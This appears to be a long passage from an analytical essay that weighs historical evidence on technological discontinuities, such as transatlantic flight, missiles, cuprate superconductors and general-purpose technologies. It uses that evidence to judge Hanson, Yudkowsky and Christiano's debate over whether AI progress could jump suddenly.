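The starting dates in Sempere's database also allow a rough estimate of how often technologies have their first big jump. Excluding printing, there were 11 first jumps in a total of about 9,500 years, or a little over 0.1 percent a year for each technology. The total counts each technology's years from 1750 or its beginning until its first big jump, or until 2020 if it never had one. If only a third of the big jumps were large and robust, the rate for those would be about 0.04 percent a year.

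### What range do the two studies support?

AI Impacts measured its jumps but chose cases that were likely to have them. Sempere used a fairer sample but made almost no measurements. Each AI Impacts trend is also a single metric, while each of Sempere's technologies has many metrics on which it could jump. His 8 percent partly depends on AI Impacts' 32 percent, so the studies are not fully independent.

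Given those cautions, it seems reasonable to estimate that about one technology in ten has made a large, robust jump at some point in its history. The figure could be about one in four if Sempere's looser judgements are right. Even if every judgement were correct, chance in the selection of the 50 technologies would leave the usual 95 percent range around 12 out of 50 running from about 14 to 37 percent.

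The chance in any one year is far smaller, roughly 0.02 to 0.1 percent. Several of Sempere's readers thought an annual figure was more relevant to AI, because the concern is about a jump near human-level ability, not at any time in the field's history. Sempere gave AI about a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump and, if it is going to have one, perhaps a 2 percent chance each year. He said he had not reached those numbers in a principled way.

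A 0.1 percent chance of a jump each year adds up to a 1 percent chance over ten years, and a 1 percent chance each year adds up to nearly 10 percent. The higher rate is appropriate only if there is some reason to think that AI is the kind of technology that jumps.

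## Does progress come mostly from a few large innovations or from many small ones?

Hanson doubts foom partly because he thinks most progress comes from many small innovations. Cost records for industrial products mostly support him. But a few inventions can earn most of the money in an industry, and some of the largest improvements in algorithms came in a single step.

### Hanson's argument

A team that keeps a discovery secret could get far ahead if a handful of innovations supply most of the gain in its field, but only slightly ahead if the gain comes mostly from thousands of small ones. Hanson expects AI to be a field of small innovations because he thinks nearly every other field is. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that most of the value of what people learn at school or at work, and of what firms know, lies in many specific tools, and relatively little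 in the most general ones. He also thought that big ideas, like Engelbart's, usually need many smaller ones, which spreads their effects over time.

He offered little evidence in the interview. He said that the most-cited papers in a field receive a fairly small share of its citations. He also remembered a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement, but he didn't say where it came from. Otherwise he appealed to the "generic innovation literature" without naming any studies.

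### What cost records show

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how smoothly costs fall. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 products, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. They then modelled each one as a random walk around an exponential trend:

*y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)*

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change in *y*, and *n* is a random shock. Each shock shifts the cost permanently, and the next year's change starts from the new level.

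They tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using the previous six years of costs to predict up to 20 years ahead, and comparing them with what happened. The errors were about as large as the model predicted, as long as it allowed for good years tending to follow good years. They found little evidence of heavy tails, which would produce extreme errors more often than a bell curve does. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

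In their data, the cost of solar panels fell by about 10 percent a year, and a typical yearly shock was about 15 percent. Gaining ten extra years of progress in one year would require a shock more than six times that size, which would essentially never happen if shocks followed a bell curve. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, but a typical shock still equaled only about a year of ordinary progress.

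This doesn't rule out rare jumps. The 53 records contain only about 1,000 years of data combined. If large, robust jumps happened at AI Impacts' average rate of one per thousand years, we would expect about one in the whole dataset, with a more than one-in-three chance of finding none. Cost records also can't begin until somebody is making the product, so they leave out whatever breakthrough made it possible.

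Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, divided 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 areas of technology and estimated how fast each one improves. The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent a year for a type of software for managing computer networks. Researchers had measured performance directly in only about 30 areas, so the estimates for the rest are based on how central their patents are in the network of citations. The method assumes steady exponential growth, so it can't reveal jumps.

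But the range of rates matters for takeoff. In an area where performance more than triples every year, a team one year behind has less than a third of the leader's performance, even if nobody makes a jump.

### Why other studies found steps

Other researchers have described much less even progress. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported in 2005 that technologies improved in sudden steps separated by long plateaus. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued in 1986 that occasional discontinuities interrupt long periods of small improvements. According to Park and Magee, Tushman and Anderson gave examples from cement, glass, airlines and microcomputers.

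These findings can be compatible with smooth cost trends because the studies track different things. A single design may improve quickly and then stall, while the best performance in the field may keep rising as new designs replace old ones. Singh and colleagues think the S-shaped curves that earlier writers reported are short stretches of a noisy exponential trend. An industry's average cost is smoother still, because firms take years to replace old equipment.

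Researchers also use different definitions of a discontinuity. Park and Magee cite a 1998 study by Rice and colleagues, who looked for innovations that could improve performance five to ten times and cut costs by 30 to 50 percent. In Farmer and Lafond's data, hard disks became about 44 percent cheaper every year, so a cut of that size would be about one year of normal progress. The cost of geothermal electricity fell by only about 5 percent a year, so the same cut would equal 7 to 14 years of progress.

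### Large inventions and small improvements

Case studies of single industries can separate major innovations from minor ones more directly. In a 1962 study of the inventions behind oil refining, John Enos found that improving a refining process contributed more to progress than introducing it had. In a 1965 study of DuPont's rayon plants, Samuel Hollander found that minor technical changes generally reduced costs by more than major ones did. Singh and colleagues warn that lists of important inventions exaggerate the role of single inventions, because much progress comes from a series of them.

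This is the kind of evidence Hanson needed, but it doesn't make the major innovations unimportant. Engineers can't improve a process until someone introduces it, so crediting each cost reduction to the change that immediately caused it gives the original invention too little credit.

Many small innovations can also produce a sudden result. *Lumpiness*, a page on a personal wiki, distinguishes two ways that small insights might add up. Each one could make an AI slightly better, which seems to be what Hanson imagines. Or most of them could do almost nothing until the last missing piece is in place. The first nuclear bomb needed many improvements, none of which could produce a nuclear explosion alone. So Hanson could be right about the size of innovations even if AI made a large jump. A rival with most of the pieces would still have a good chance of catching up quickly, unless the last one was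 hard to find or copy.

### How unequal is the value of inventions?

Studies of the value of inventions are harder to reconcile with Hanson's view. F. M. Scherer, Dietmar Harhoff and others have found that a small number of inventions account for a large share of the total value, though how large a share depends on the shape of the distribution.

A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of innovations worth more than *x* is proportional to *x^(−a)*. The number *a* is the tail index, and a lower index means more inequality. If *a* is above 1, the most valuable fraction *p* of innovations holds this share of the total:

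*share = p^(1 − 1/a)*

For the top 1 percent, *p* is 0.01. With an index of 1.5, the exponent is one third, and 0.01 to the power of one third is about 0.22. Setting *p* to 0.001 gives a rough share for the single best of a thousand innovations.

| Tail index | Share held by the top 1 percent | Rough share held by the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 32% |

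With an index of 3, Hanson is clearly right, since ordinary innovations supply nearly all the value. At 1.5, he is right that most of the value lies outside the top 1 percent, but a team that found the best innovation in a thousand would still have a tenth of the total. Below about 1.18, the top 1 percent account for more than half the value, and his claim is false. Hanson told AI Impacts that the value of tools follows a power law, which is the same kind of distribution, but he didn't give an index, and without one a power law is compatible with either side of the argument.

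*Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reports an index of only about two-thirds for the value of new drugs. With an index that low, the distribution has no finite average, so the formula above doesn't work. As the number of drugs grows, the ratio of their total value to the value of the best one averages about three. Commercial drugs therefore don't fit Hanson's picture at all.

The evidence on patents is less clear. The same paper reports that the values of about 800 valuable patents in a sample of Scherer's fit a lognormal distribution better than a Pareto one. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The concentration of value can also be mild or extreme here. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the top 1 percent of patents hold about 9 percent of the value, but if it is 2, they hold about 37 percent. *Topology and Evolution of Technology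 Innovation Networks* reports that researchers also haven't agreed on which distribution describes patent citations.

Commercial value is also an imperfect measure of how much an invention improves things. A drug that works slightly better than its rivals can take most of the market, and one for a common disease can earn far more than an equally innovative one for a rare disease. The drug figures show that rewards are very uneven, which matters if a project needs money to grow, but they don't show that medical progress is equally uneven.

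Extreme inequality in the value of innovations can favour large projects over small ones. *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* shows that if sales are so unequal that their tail index is below 1, a company's sales per product tend to rise with the number of products it develops. With an index of two-thirds, a company with ten times as many products would typically have about 32 times the sales, because it has more chances of finding an enormous success. The calculation leaves out differences in how firms organise and fund research. Still, if the next great advance in AI is rare and hard to predict, the organisation making the most attempts has the best chance of finding it. This is a reason to worry more about one large project than about a small team overtaking everyone.

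### Could citations show whether AI is different?

In March 2018, Hanson proposed a test of how lumpy AI progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed earlier Go programs after discarding human knowledge of the game, as evidence of sudden progress. Hanson replied that one big advance shouldn't much change estimates of the usual size of advances, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change estimates of the usual size of earthquakes. He thought two in a row would be stronger evidence.

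Hanson's test uses citations to measure a paper's importance. Citation distributions look almost the same in most disciplines once researchers divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. He reasoned that if recent machine learning were much lumpier than other research, its citations should be more unequal. He expected little difference, but he didn't make the comparison, and nobody seems to have published one since.

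Hanson later added his own objection, that citations might depend on a paper's rank in its field and not on the size of its contribution. If the best paper of the year always got a hundred times as many citations as a typical one, whether it was a huge advance or only slightly better than the rest, fields that progress by leaps would have the same citation pattern as fields that progress by small steps. He thought this would be surprising and wanted to see clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields.

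The similarity between fields is some reason to suspect that citations miss real differences. Hanson told AI Impacts that mathematics has very lumpy and powerful core results, yet its citations follow the same distribution as those of other fields. Patent citations raise a similar doubt. Among the leading patents in magnetic data storage, Park and Magee found a slight negative correlation (−0.215) between how often other patents cited one and how far its ideas persisted in later inventions. Looking only at leading patents can weaken a correlation, but among these patents, citation counts were a poor guide to lasting influence.

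*Lumpiness* also questions whether foom requires AI to be unusually lumpy. If citations follow a power law in every field, every field may already be lumpy, and ordinary lumpiness might be enough for foom. Hanson's test could show that machine learning resembles other research, but not how large a lead the best idea in an ordinary field would give one team.

### Algorithms

Algorithms are a closer comparison for AI than chemicals or solar panels, and their progress has been very uneven. In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one type of problem. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. About half of the families had barely improved, while 14 percent had improved dramatically. Between 30 and 43 percent had improved at least as fast as computer hardware did under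 Moore's law. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that this range applies to problems of moderate size, with about a million inputs.

A high average rate doesn't show whether a family of algorithms improved steadily or all at once. If an algorithm becomes a thousand times faster in a single step during a 50-year history, its average improvement is about 15 percent a year. Li and colleagues examined individual steps for a few problems, and also studied how much faster 118 problems can be solved when an approximate answer is accepted in place of an exact one. For 85 to 90 percent of the 118 problems, approximation brought no noticeable increase in speed. Most of the rest could be solved enormously faster, with few cases in between.

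The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of stops, is one of the cases of enormous improvement. Researchers needed the equivalent of 136 years on one processor to find an exact answer for 85,900 stops. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, and its route is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest one. The known exact methods' running time grows exponentially with the number of stops, while the approximate method's grows only with the cube of that number. The first approximate method to avoid exponential growth was therefore a huge jump, and later ones brought several smaller jumps.

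These comparisons use theoretical running times and ignore some practical overhead, so the speed-ups are approximate. But on large problems, the gain from replacing exponential growth with cubic growth is too large for that overhead to cancel. Hanson may be right that most innovations in computer science bring small gains, but for some problems one idea supplied nearly all of the speed-up.

Combining many problems can hide this. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes software for linear programming, a method that businesses use for tasks such as planning production. It doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, even on unchanged hardware. The trend was surprisingly steady, partly because the benchmark averaged many problems of varying difficulty. (The head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark, so he had a reason to show fast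 progress.)

An AI system's general ability is also an average over many tasks. If each new idea helps with only a few of them, the average should rise smoothly even when progress on individual tasks is sudden. An idea that suddenly improved most of the tasks at once would make the average jump too.

### Hanson's own exception

Hanson does think that "meta-innovations", which unlike ordinary innovations improve the process of innovation itself, are very lumpy. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he counted four that greatly sped up growth: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. He estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years after culture appeared, every thousand years after farming and every fifteen years after industry. He argued that almost all meta-innovation so far had come in these four lumps, each of which took much less time than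 the economy had previously needed to double.

Historians don't agree about all four. *Invention and Rebellion* (Mokyr 1998) describes a continuing dispute among scholars over whether the Industrial Revolution was a great discontinuity. Hanson also noted that writing and computers looked like major meta-innovations but did not change the growth rate when they appeared.

Even so, this exception matters more for AI than the locomotive record does. An AI that could do research would improve the process of innovation, so Hanson's history gives some reason to expect sudden effects. He predicted another lump within about 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. But he thought all four earlier lumps came from better ways of spreading innovations, whereas foom requires one project to keep its innovations to itself.

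## What makes a technology jump?

The average rate of past jumps is a good guide to a new technology only if jumps happen more or less at random, and they don't seem to. AI Impacts found ten large, robust jumps. Four of them involved crossing the Atlantic, and each happened when a much faster way of carrying people, weapons or messages became able to make the crossing. Two more, nuclear weapons and the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, relied on newly discovered physics. The other four were a pyramid, a ship, a gun and a bridge, whose builders seem to have had unusual reasons to build them. This grouping is rough, because several of the ten had more than one cause, but it helps show which jumps people could have predicted.

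### Thresholds

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified First World War bomber. They took about 16 hours and averaged roughly four times the speed of the record-holding liner.

Aircraft speed had improved gradually. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. (Even that overstates its lead, since it compares a plane's top speed with a ship's average.) But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting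 the transatlantic record, so when they finally had the range, all of that improvement entered the record in a single day.

The straight-line formula for the size of a jump, slightly rearranged, shows what matters here:

*D = (n − s) / r*

In this version, *n* is the new technology's speed on the day it first qualifies for the record, *s* is the speed the old technology should have reached by then, and *r* is the old technology's yearly gain. The jump is large if the new technology has been improving much faster than the old one and takes a long time to qualify. If it qualifies while still slower than the old technology, it sets no record at first and can overtake later without a jump.

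Ballistic missiles are a more extreme case because their range depends on their speed. A missile's engines burn only at the start of the flight, so like a thrown stone it has to start fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance of

*R = v² / g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its average speed over the ground is *√(gR/2)*. For a distance of 1,600 miles, this comes to about 7,000 knots, which matches Grace's figure.

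In 1945 the Lockheed Constellation, which flew at 288 knots, broke the record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. A missile that could only just make the crossing would have been about 24 times as fast, which Grace says was enough for a jump of hundreds of years. The first missile capable of it, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots. The jump was not inevitable, because the missile would have added little if planes had reached thousands of knots first or if rockets had improved only as fast as planes did.

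An observer could in principle have predicted both jumps. For the flight, they would have plotted the range and speed of aircraft separately, estimated when range would pass 1,600 miles, and read off the expected speed for that date.

There was strong evidence of the missile's coming jump by 1944, when a German V-2 rocket reached an altitude of 174.6 kilometres. By the same simplified physics, going that high takes a launch speed of about 3,600 knots, more than ten times the Constellation's speed, and a rocket launched that fast could travel about 217 miles. Range grows with the square of speed, so crossing the Atlantic required a launch speed less than three times as high. Anyone who worked this out could have predicted an enormous jump thirteen years before it happened, although not the exact date.

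Grace thinks someone watching the trends could plausibly have forecast the missile's jump, but she doesn't mention anyone who did. The threshold that mattered is also easier to identify in hindsight.

### New physics

The jump in superconductors was much harder to predict. Physicists discovered the first superconductor, mercury, in 1911. It loses all electrical resistance below 4.2 kelvin, and later materials raised the temperature record by an average of about 0.4 kelvin a year. A 1957 theory of how superconductors work seemed to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

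In 1983 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who were looking for better superconductors, switched from the usual metal alloys to oxides. Three years later they found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. The discovery surprised theorists and won a Nobel Prize, but it was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend. Then, in 1987, a related material, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, superconducted at over 90 kelvin. At the old pace, that 60-kelvin increase would have taken nearly 150 years. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

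The new ceramics, known as cuprates, were not bound by the limit that seemed to apply to the alloys. Before 1986 there was no record of cuprates to extrapolate, whereas aircraft had been flying for sixteen years before Alcock and Brown. The 1986 discovery gave a year's warning, but this may have been luck, since there would have been no warning if someone had happened to test YBa₂Cu₃O₇ first. Grace wondered whether there was a good reason for the least surprising cuprate to come first. She guessed that there were many unsurprising ones, and that a material becomes famous only if people find it before the more exciting ones.

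Nuclear weapons also drew on new physics, though they needed a critical mass of material and a huge budget as well. But new physics usually doesn't produce a jump. Grace looked briefly at a list of about 70 twentieth-century scientific advances and thought probably far fewer of them had immediately given people a new ability. AI Impacts also tracked eight basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of artificial light, and they averaged only one jump each.

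### Unusual demand and personal ambition

The Paris Gun's jump in altitude seems to have happened because nobody had previously wanted such a weapon. Its shells reached 42.3 kilometres, about six times the previous overall record in AI Impacts' data, which was set by a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803. Grace instead compares the gun with an earlier German one that reached about a mile. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians and was willing to sacrifice accuracy and explosive power. Grace suggests that a gun like this may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, the jump came from a change in what an army wanted rather than a sudden advance in gunnery.

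The Great Eastern was similar. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. The George Washington Bridge, by contrast, had an obvious use, since it connected New York City with New Jersey and later became the busiest road bridge in the world. Its designer also relied on an unproven theory that the weight of a long deck would help hold it steady. The bridge was about 350 times as long as it was thick, while the ratio for most long suspension bridges was 60 to 1. The valuable site and the new idea probably both contributed to the jump.

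The transatlantic telegraph also owed a lot to one man, Cyrus Field. He seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866, and he put in a lot of his own money. When the 1858 cable failed, the public lost confidence, and he couldn't raise enough money to continue until 1864. The next cable snapped after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it. He then formed a new company and succeeded in 1866.

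Grace thinks Field may have brought forward fast communication across the Atlantic by years, but she doubts that he much affected the size of the jumps. An unfinished cable carries no messages, and even a bad finished one carries a short message far faster than a ship, so a cable laid by someone else ten years later would also have been a huge jump. Brunel's ambition, however, determined how big his ship was, and without him there might have been no jump in ship size at all.

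### Which metrics jump most?

Unusual demand may help explain why jumps were more common in single features, such as size or height, than in how well a product does its main job. AI Impacts' 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, and its other 22 trends averaged 0.7.

| What the metric measures | Trends | Jumps per trend | Share of trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
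| A basic physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Other kinds | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

Eleven of the 22 product trends had a large jump, but none of the six that measure performance did. Six is a small sample, but chance alone probably doesn't explain this. If the eleven were a random selection from the 22, the chance that they would include none of the performance measures would be about 1 in 160. This calculation treats the trends as independent, but some of the feature trends overlap, such as the various measures of the tallest structure. Grace also warns that jumps in features may be easier to spot, in which case the researchers would have picked the features that jumped and missed the performance measures that did.

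Grace links jumps to sharp changes in the rate of progress, but calls this only "a quick observation". The link makes sense if a new technology brings its own rate of improvement. In flight airspeed, for example, the Fairey Delta 2 made a 19-year jump in 1956, and the average yearly gain then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

Part of the link may come from measuring jumps in years of progress at the old pace. The superconductor record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the arrival of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by about 5.7 afterward, so one year at the new pace equals almost 14 at the old one. Even if the pace had changed without a leap, a record set a year later would still count as a jump of nearly 13 years, after subtracting the year that had passed.

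### Does competition prevent jumps?

Features may also jump more often because fewer people are trying to improve them. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that working out how to make a slightly worse version of something is usually easier than working out how to make the thing itself. If many people want it, someone will probably make the worse version first, and progress will look gradual. This requires that many people are trying and that the worse version is almost as useful.

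Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in an online conversation published that November by MIRI (2021), a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky agreed that there is nearly always an earlier, worse version of a technology, but he thought it often had almost no effect. He said the prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not slower aeroplanes that already flew, and that there was no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

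He also thought that large investments tend to follow an exciting result. A company may put $100 million into an approach only after it has worked impressively, so the competition that is supposed to smooth progress may not exist beforehand. Christiano accepted that technologies are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. But he separately predicted that spending on the relevant AI technologies would become very large, until the main limit was the supply of skilled workers. His case for smooth progress in AI therefore depends partly on a forecast about investment, which the history of other technologies can't confirm.

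Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed similarly about Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so the gap was like a jump in a neglected feature. Yudkowsky replied that the gap still shows such changes are possible.

The Paris Gun and the Great Eastern fit Christiano's argument well, since hardly anyone else was trying to build such things. The transatlantic flight is harder for his argument to explain, because the record for crossing the ocean jumped even though competition was producing steadily better planes. The Daily Mail had offered a large cash prize, and several teams were preparing to compete for it. A slightly worse version even came first. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew flew across in several stages, one of which covered more than half the ocean in about 15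 hours. But the whole crossing took more than ten days, which was too slow to set a record.

The missile is a similar case, because a rocket with half the necessary range could not reach America. Christiano's argument fails in cases like these because a slightly worse version is much less useful. They don't fit Yudkowsky's picture of a neglected approach very well either, because governments and companies were already putting serious effort into planes and rockets. The United States, for example, first launched its Atlas missile in 1957, the same year as the R-7's success.

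The superconductors fit that picture better. Most researchers had been working on alloys, and Bednorz and Müller succeeded with materials that others had largely ignored. Christiano could point out that a worse cuprate came first, but only by a year. The biggest jump came after Bednorz and Müller's discovery set off a rush of research on similar materials. The extra effort seems to have sped up progress without making it smooth.

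A better test would compare how often trends jump with how much people were spending to improve them. Grace listed this as an open question. The fact that features jump more often than overall performance can't answer it, because the difference may have another cause. A designer can improve one feature a lot by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris Gun did with accuracy, but such sacrifices don't help to improve the whole product.

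## How often has one advance improved many abilities at once?

Economists have counted about two dozen technologies in history that came to affect most of the economy. The ones they have measured took decades to do so, because the early versions were poor or because people had to rebuild their factories around them. Human culture, farming and industry are the strongest historical examples of breadth, because they changed almost everything people could do. But they took centuries or longer, and the evidence about culture and farming is thin.

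### What counts as broad?

Breadth is the range of tasks or sectors that one advance improves. It's easy to overestimate, for several reasons.

Foom would require an advance more like a pill that improved every kind of thinking than like a better screw. People use screws almost everywhere, but a better one would help only a little in each place and wouldn't make anyone better at much else. The pill would be far more powerful, because whoever took it would immediately get better at science, strategy and business.

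"Electricity" refers to a family of inventions, including dynamos, alternators, transformers and transmission lines, that came from different people over many decades. Anyone who treats them as one very broad advance will credit it with far more than any single invention achieved.

### Hanson's argument from scope

Hanson also used breadth to answer Yudkowsky's argument from Go programs. He argued that one innovation can transform a product that does very few things, and a Go program only has to play Go. One of Hanson's readers mentioned a similar case in Arimaa, another board game. The program that beat the best human player had gained about 400 rating points in a year, roughly 160 of them from two changes.

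Broader systems seem to improve more steadily. An operating system does many things, so it takes much larger teams, who share tools with other developers, and no single innovation affects its overall performance much. A national economy, which is broader still, grows much more steadily than a firm does. A firm can also profit from keeping its methods secret, but a big country that stopped exchanging ideas with others would hurt itself badly. Hanson thinks a human-level AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a product's. He therefore expects many teams at many firms to build it together, with none of them far ahead.

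The statistics of averages show when this argument works. Suppose a system has *N* equally important abilities. Each improves every year by an amount with standard deviation *σ*, and the gains in any two abilities have correlation *ρ*. The standard deviation of the average gain is then

*σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)*

If *σ* is 20 percentage points, *N* is 400 and the gains are independent, the average gain varies by only 1 point from year to year. But if the correlation is 0.25, it varies by about 10 points, and adding more abilities barely reduces this. A broad system improves smoothly only if most innovations each help just a few of its abilities.

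Hanson accepts that innovations differ in how general they are. He thinks people who expect foom must believe that a small, secretive team can find innovations far more general than those in ordinary products and software. He asked them to support this with a dataset of software projects, but he gave no data for his own description of how software normally improves.

### General-purpose technologies

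Economists call the broadest technologies general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in a 1992 paper, which a journal published in 1995. These technologies spread to many sectors, keep improving, and make further invention easier in the sectors that adopt them.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, add that a general-purpose technology must have no close substitutes. They also include technologies with one basic function, such as railways and the printing press, as long as most of the economy uses them. In a 2005 book, they counted about two dozen general-purpose technologies in all of history. That averages about one every four centuries since farming began, although many of them are recent.

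Other researchers recognise only two or three since the start of the Industrial Revolution, usually steam, electricity and perhaps computing. The count depends heavily on the definition, but even two dozen is tiny compared with the more than ten million patents the United States has granted.

Some economic historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Alexander Field pointed out that the cotton gin arguably had large effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tip pen has small effects despite having many. He also questioned whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong together. Bekar and colleagues exclude the pen because it has close substitutes, but accept that the boundary is a matter of degree.

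Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas raised a more surprising doubt in 2004, when they argued that electricity didn't qualify. According to Petralia (2018), they studied patents belonging to publicly traded companies in the 1920s. They measured how widely later patents cited each one, using an index of this kind:

*generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … )*

Each *s* is the share of citations that comes from one industry. A patent that only one industry cites scores 0, and one that four industries cite equally scores 0.75. Electrical patents scored lower than patents in other fields, received fewer citations, and stopped receiving them sooner.

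Bekar and colleagues reply that citations miss most of electricity's effects. A patent for a washing machine or a radio doesn't usually cite earlier patents on generating power, even though both machines need power to work. Moser and Nicholas also lacked data on computers and communications, and many changes to factories never involved a patent. Some of the chemical inventions that scored well needed electricity.

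Other tests of electricity give mixed results. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017), using a different patent measure, finds that electricity does qualify as a general purpose technology. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) reports that Swedish industries with several uses for electricity got more output from their energy as they electrified. But *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compares manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and finds no general boost to productivity from electric power.

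Electricity seems clearly broad, since a blackout stops most of a modern city. But the defence by Bekar and colleagues has a drawback. They argue that patent data can help confirm that something is a general-purpose technology but can never show that it isn't, because failing to find evidence doesn't prove there is none. If evidence can add technologies to the list but hardly ever remove them, the count of two dozen is only a rough guide to how common broad technologies are.

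### How long did the broad effects take?

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam didn't supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) found that even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. Farming and most services hardly used it.

Crafts estimated steam's effect on productivity by adding the gain from workers having more engines and railways to the gain from steam power becoming cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across about 9.7 million horsepower, this saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, that comes to about 0.05 percent a year.

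Crafts concluded in an earlier version of his paper that steam's major impact came about 80 years after Watt's engine. The published version, Crafts (2004), puts the peak at about a hundred years. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine, which Watt improved, would add another 57 years.

Electricity was faster. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that electric lighting and factory motors reached 50 percent adoption only in the 1920s, when electricity began to affect productivity growth, about 40 years after the bulbs and generating stations appeared.

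For computing, the answer depends on the starting date. Bekar and colleagues think the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one by 1990. Crafts argues in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that computers already had a fairly large effect on productivity before 1995, although many economists in the late 1980s and the 1990s wondered why the effect seemed so small. He finds it more puzzling that anyone expected more so soon. Information and communications technology added about 0.68 percentage points to annual American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, 30 to 45 years after the first electronic computers. Steam never added as much in Britain, although differences in how statisticians measure prices exaggerate the gap.

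Growth can even slow at first. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the electrical era in the United States from 1894 and the computer era from 1971, and find that productivity slowed at the beginning of both. But this isn't inevitable, as lasers, which Bekar and colleagues count as a general-purpose technology, fitted into existing shops, hospitals and laboratories without much disruption.

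The delays seem to be getting shorter, but three technologies with debatable starting dates are too few to extrapolate from. The delays also had different causes. Steam was slow mainly because early engines were inefficient. For the same work, Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and those of the early twentieth burned 2. Electricity was slow largely because factories already had working equipment. Owners had arranged their machines around a central shaft turned by a steam engine, and at first many just replaced the engine with an electric motor. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order that production required.

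A project that built its own new facilities wouldn't have to wait for old factories to wear out, so electricity's delay is less relevant to foom than steam's. But the project would still have to turn a crude first version into one that was good at many things.

### Were any broad technologies also sudden?

None of AI Impacts' ten large, robust jumps immediately improved a wide range of abilities. They made something taller, bigger, faster or more explosive. Sempere thought printing, aviation and cars had all made big jumps on one measure, and Bekar and colleagues count all three as general-purpose technologies. But a technology can jump on one measure without suddenly improving many abilities. Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight immediately made crossing the Atlantic much faster, when most of the industries that now depend on aircraft had hardly begun to use them.

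The list of general-purpose technologies alone can't prove that broad advances are always gradual, because the definition partly guarantees that result. Bekar and colleagues require a general-purpose technology to begin in a crude form and improve over time, so an invention that arrived fully developed and transformed every sector within a year would not qualify, though nobody seems to have proposed one.

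### Humans, farming and industry

The three great accelerations in human history are harder to fit into Hanson's argument about scope, because each time growth sped up across almost the whole range of human activity. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models them using 54 estimates of world output since two million BC.

He first added together several exponential curves, each representing one way for an economy to grow. A faster-growing curve can start out tiny and later dominate the total. He then tried a more flexible formula for combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

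*C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)*
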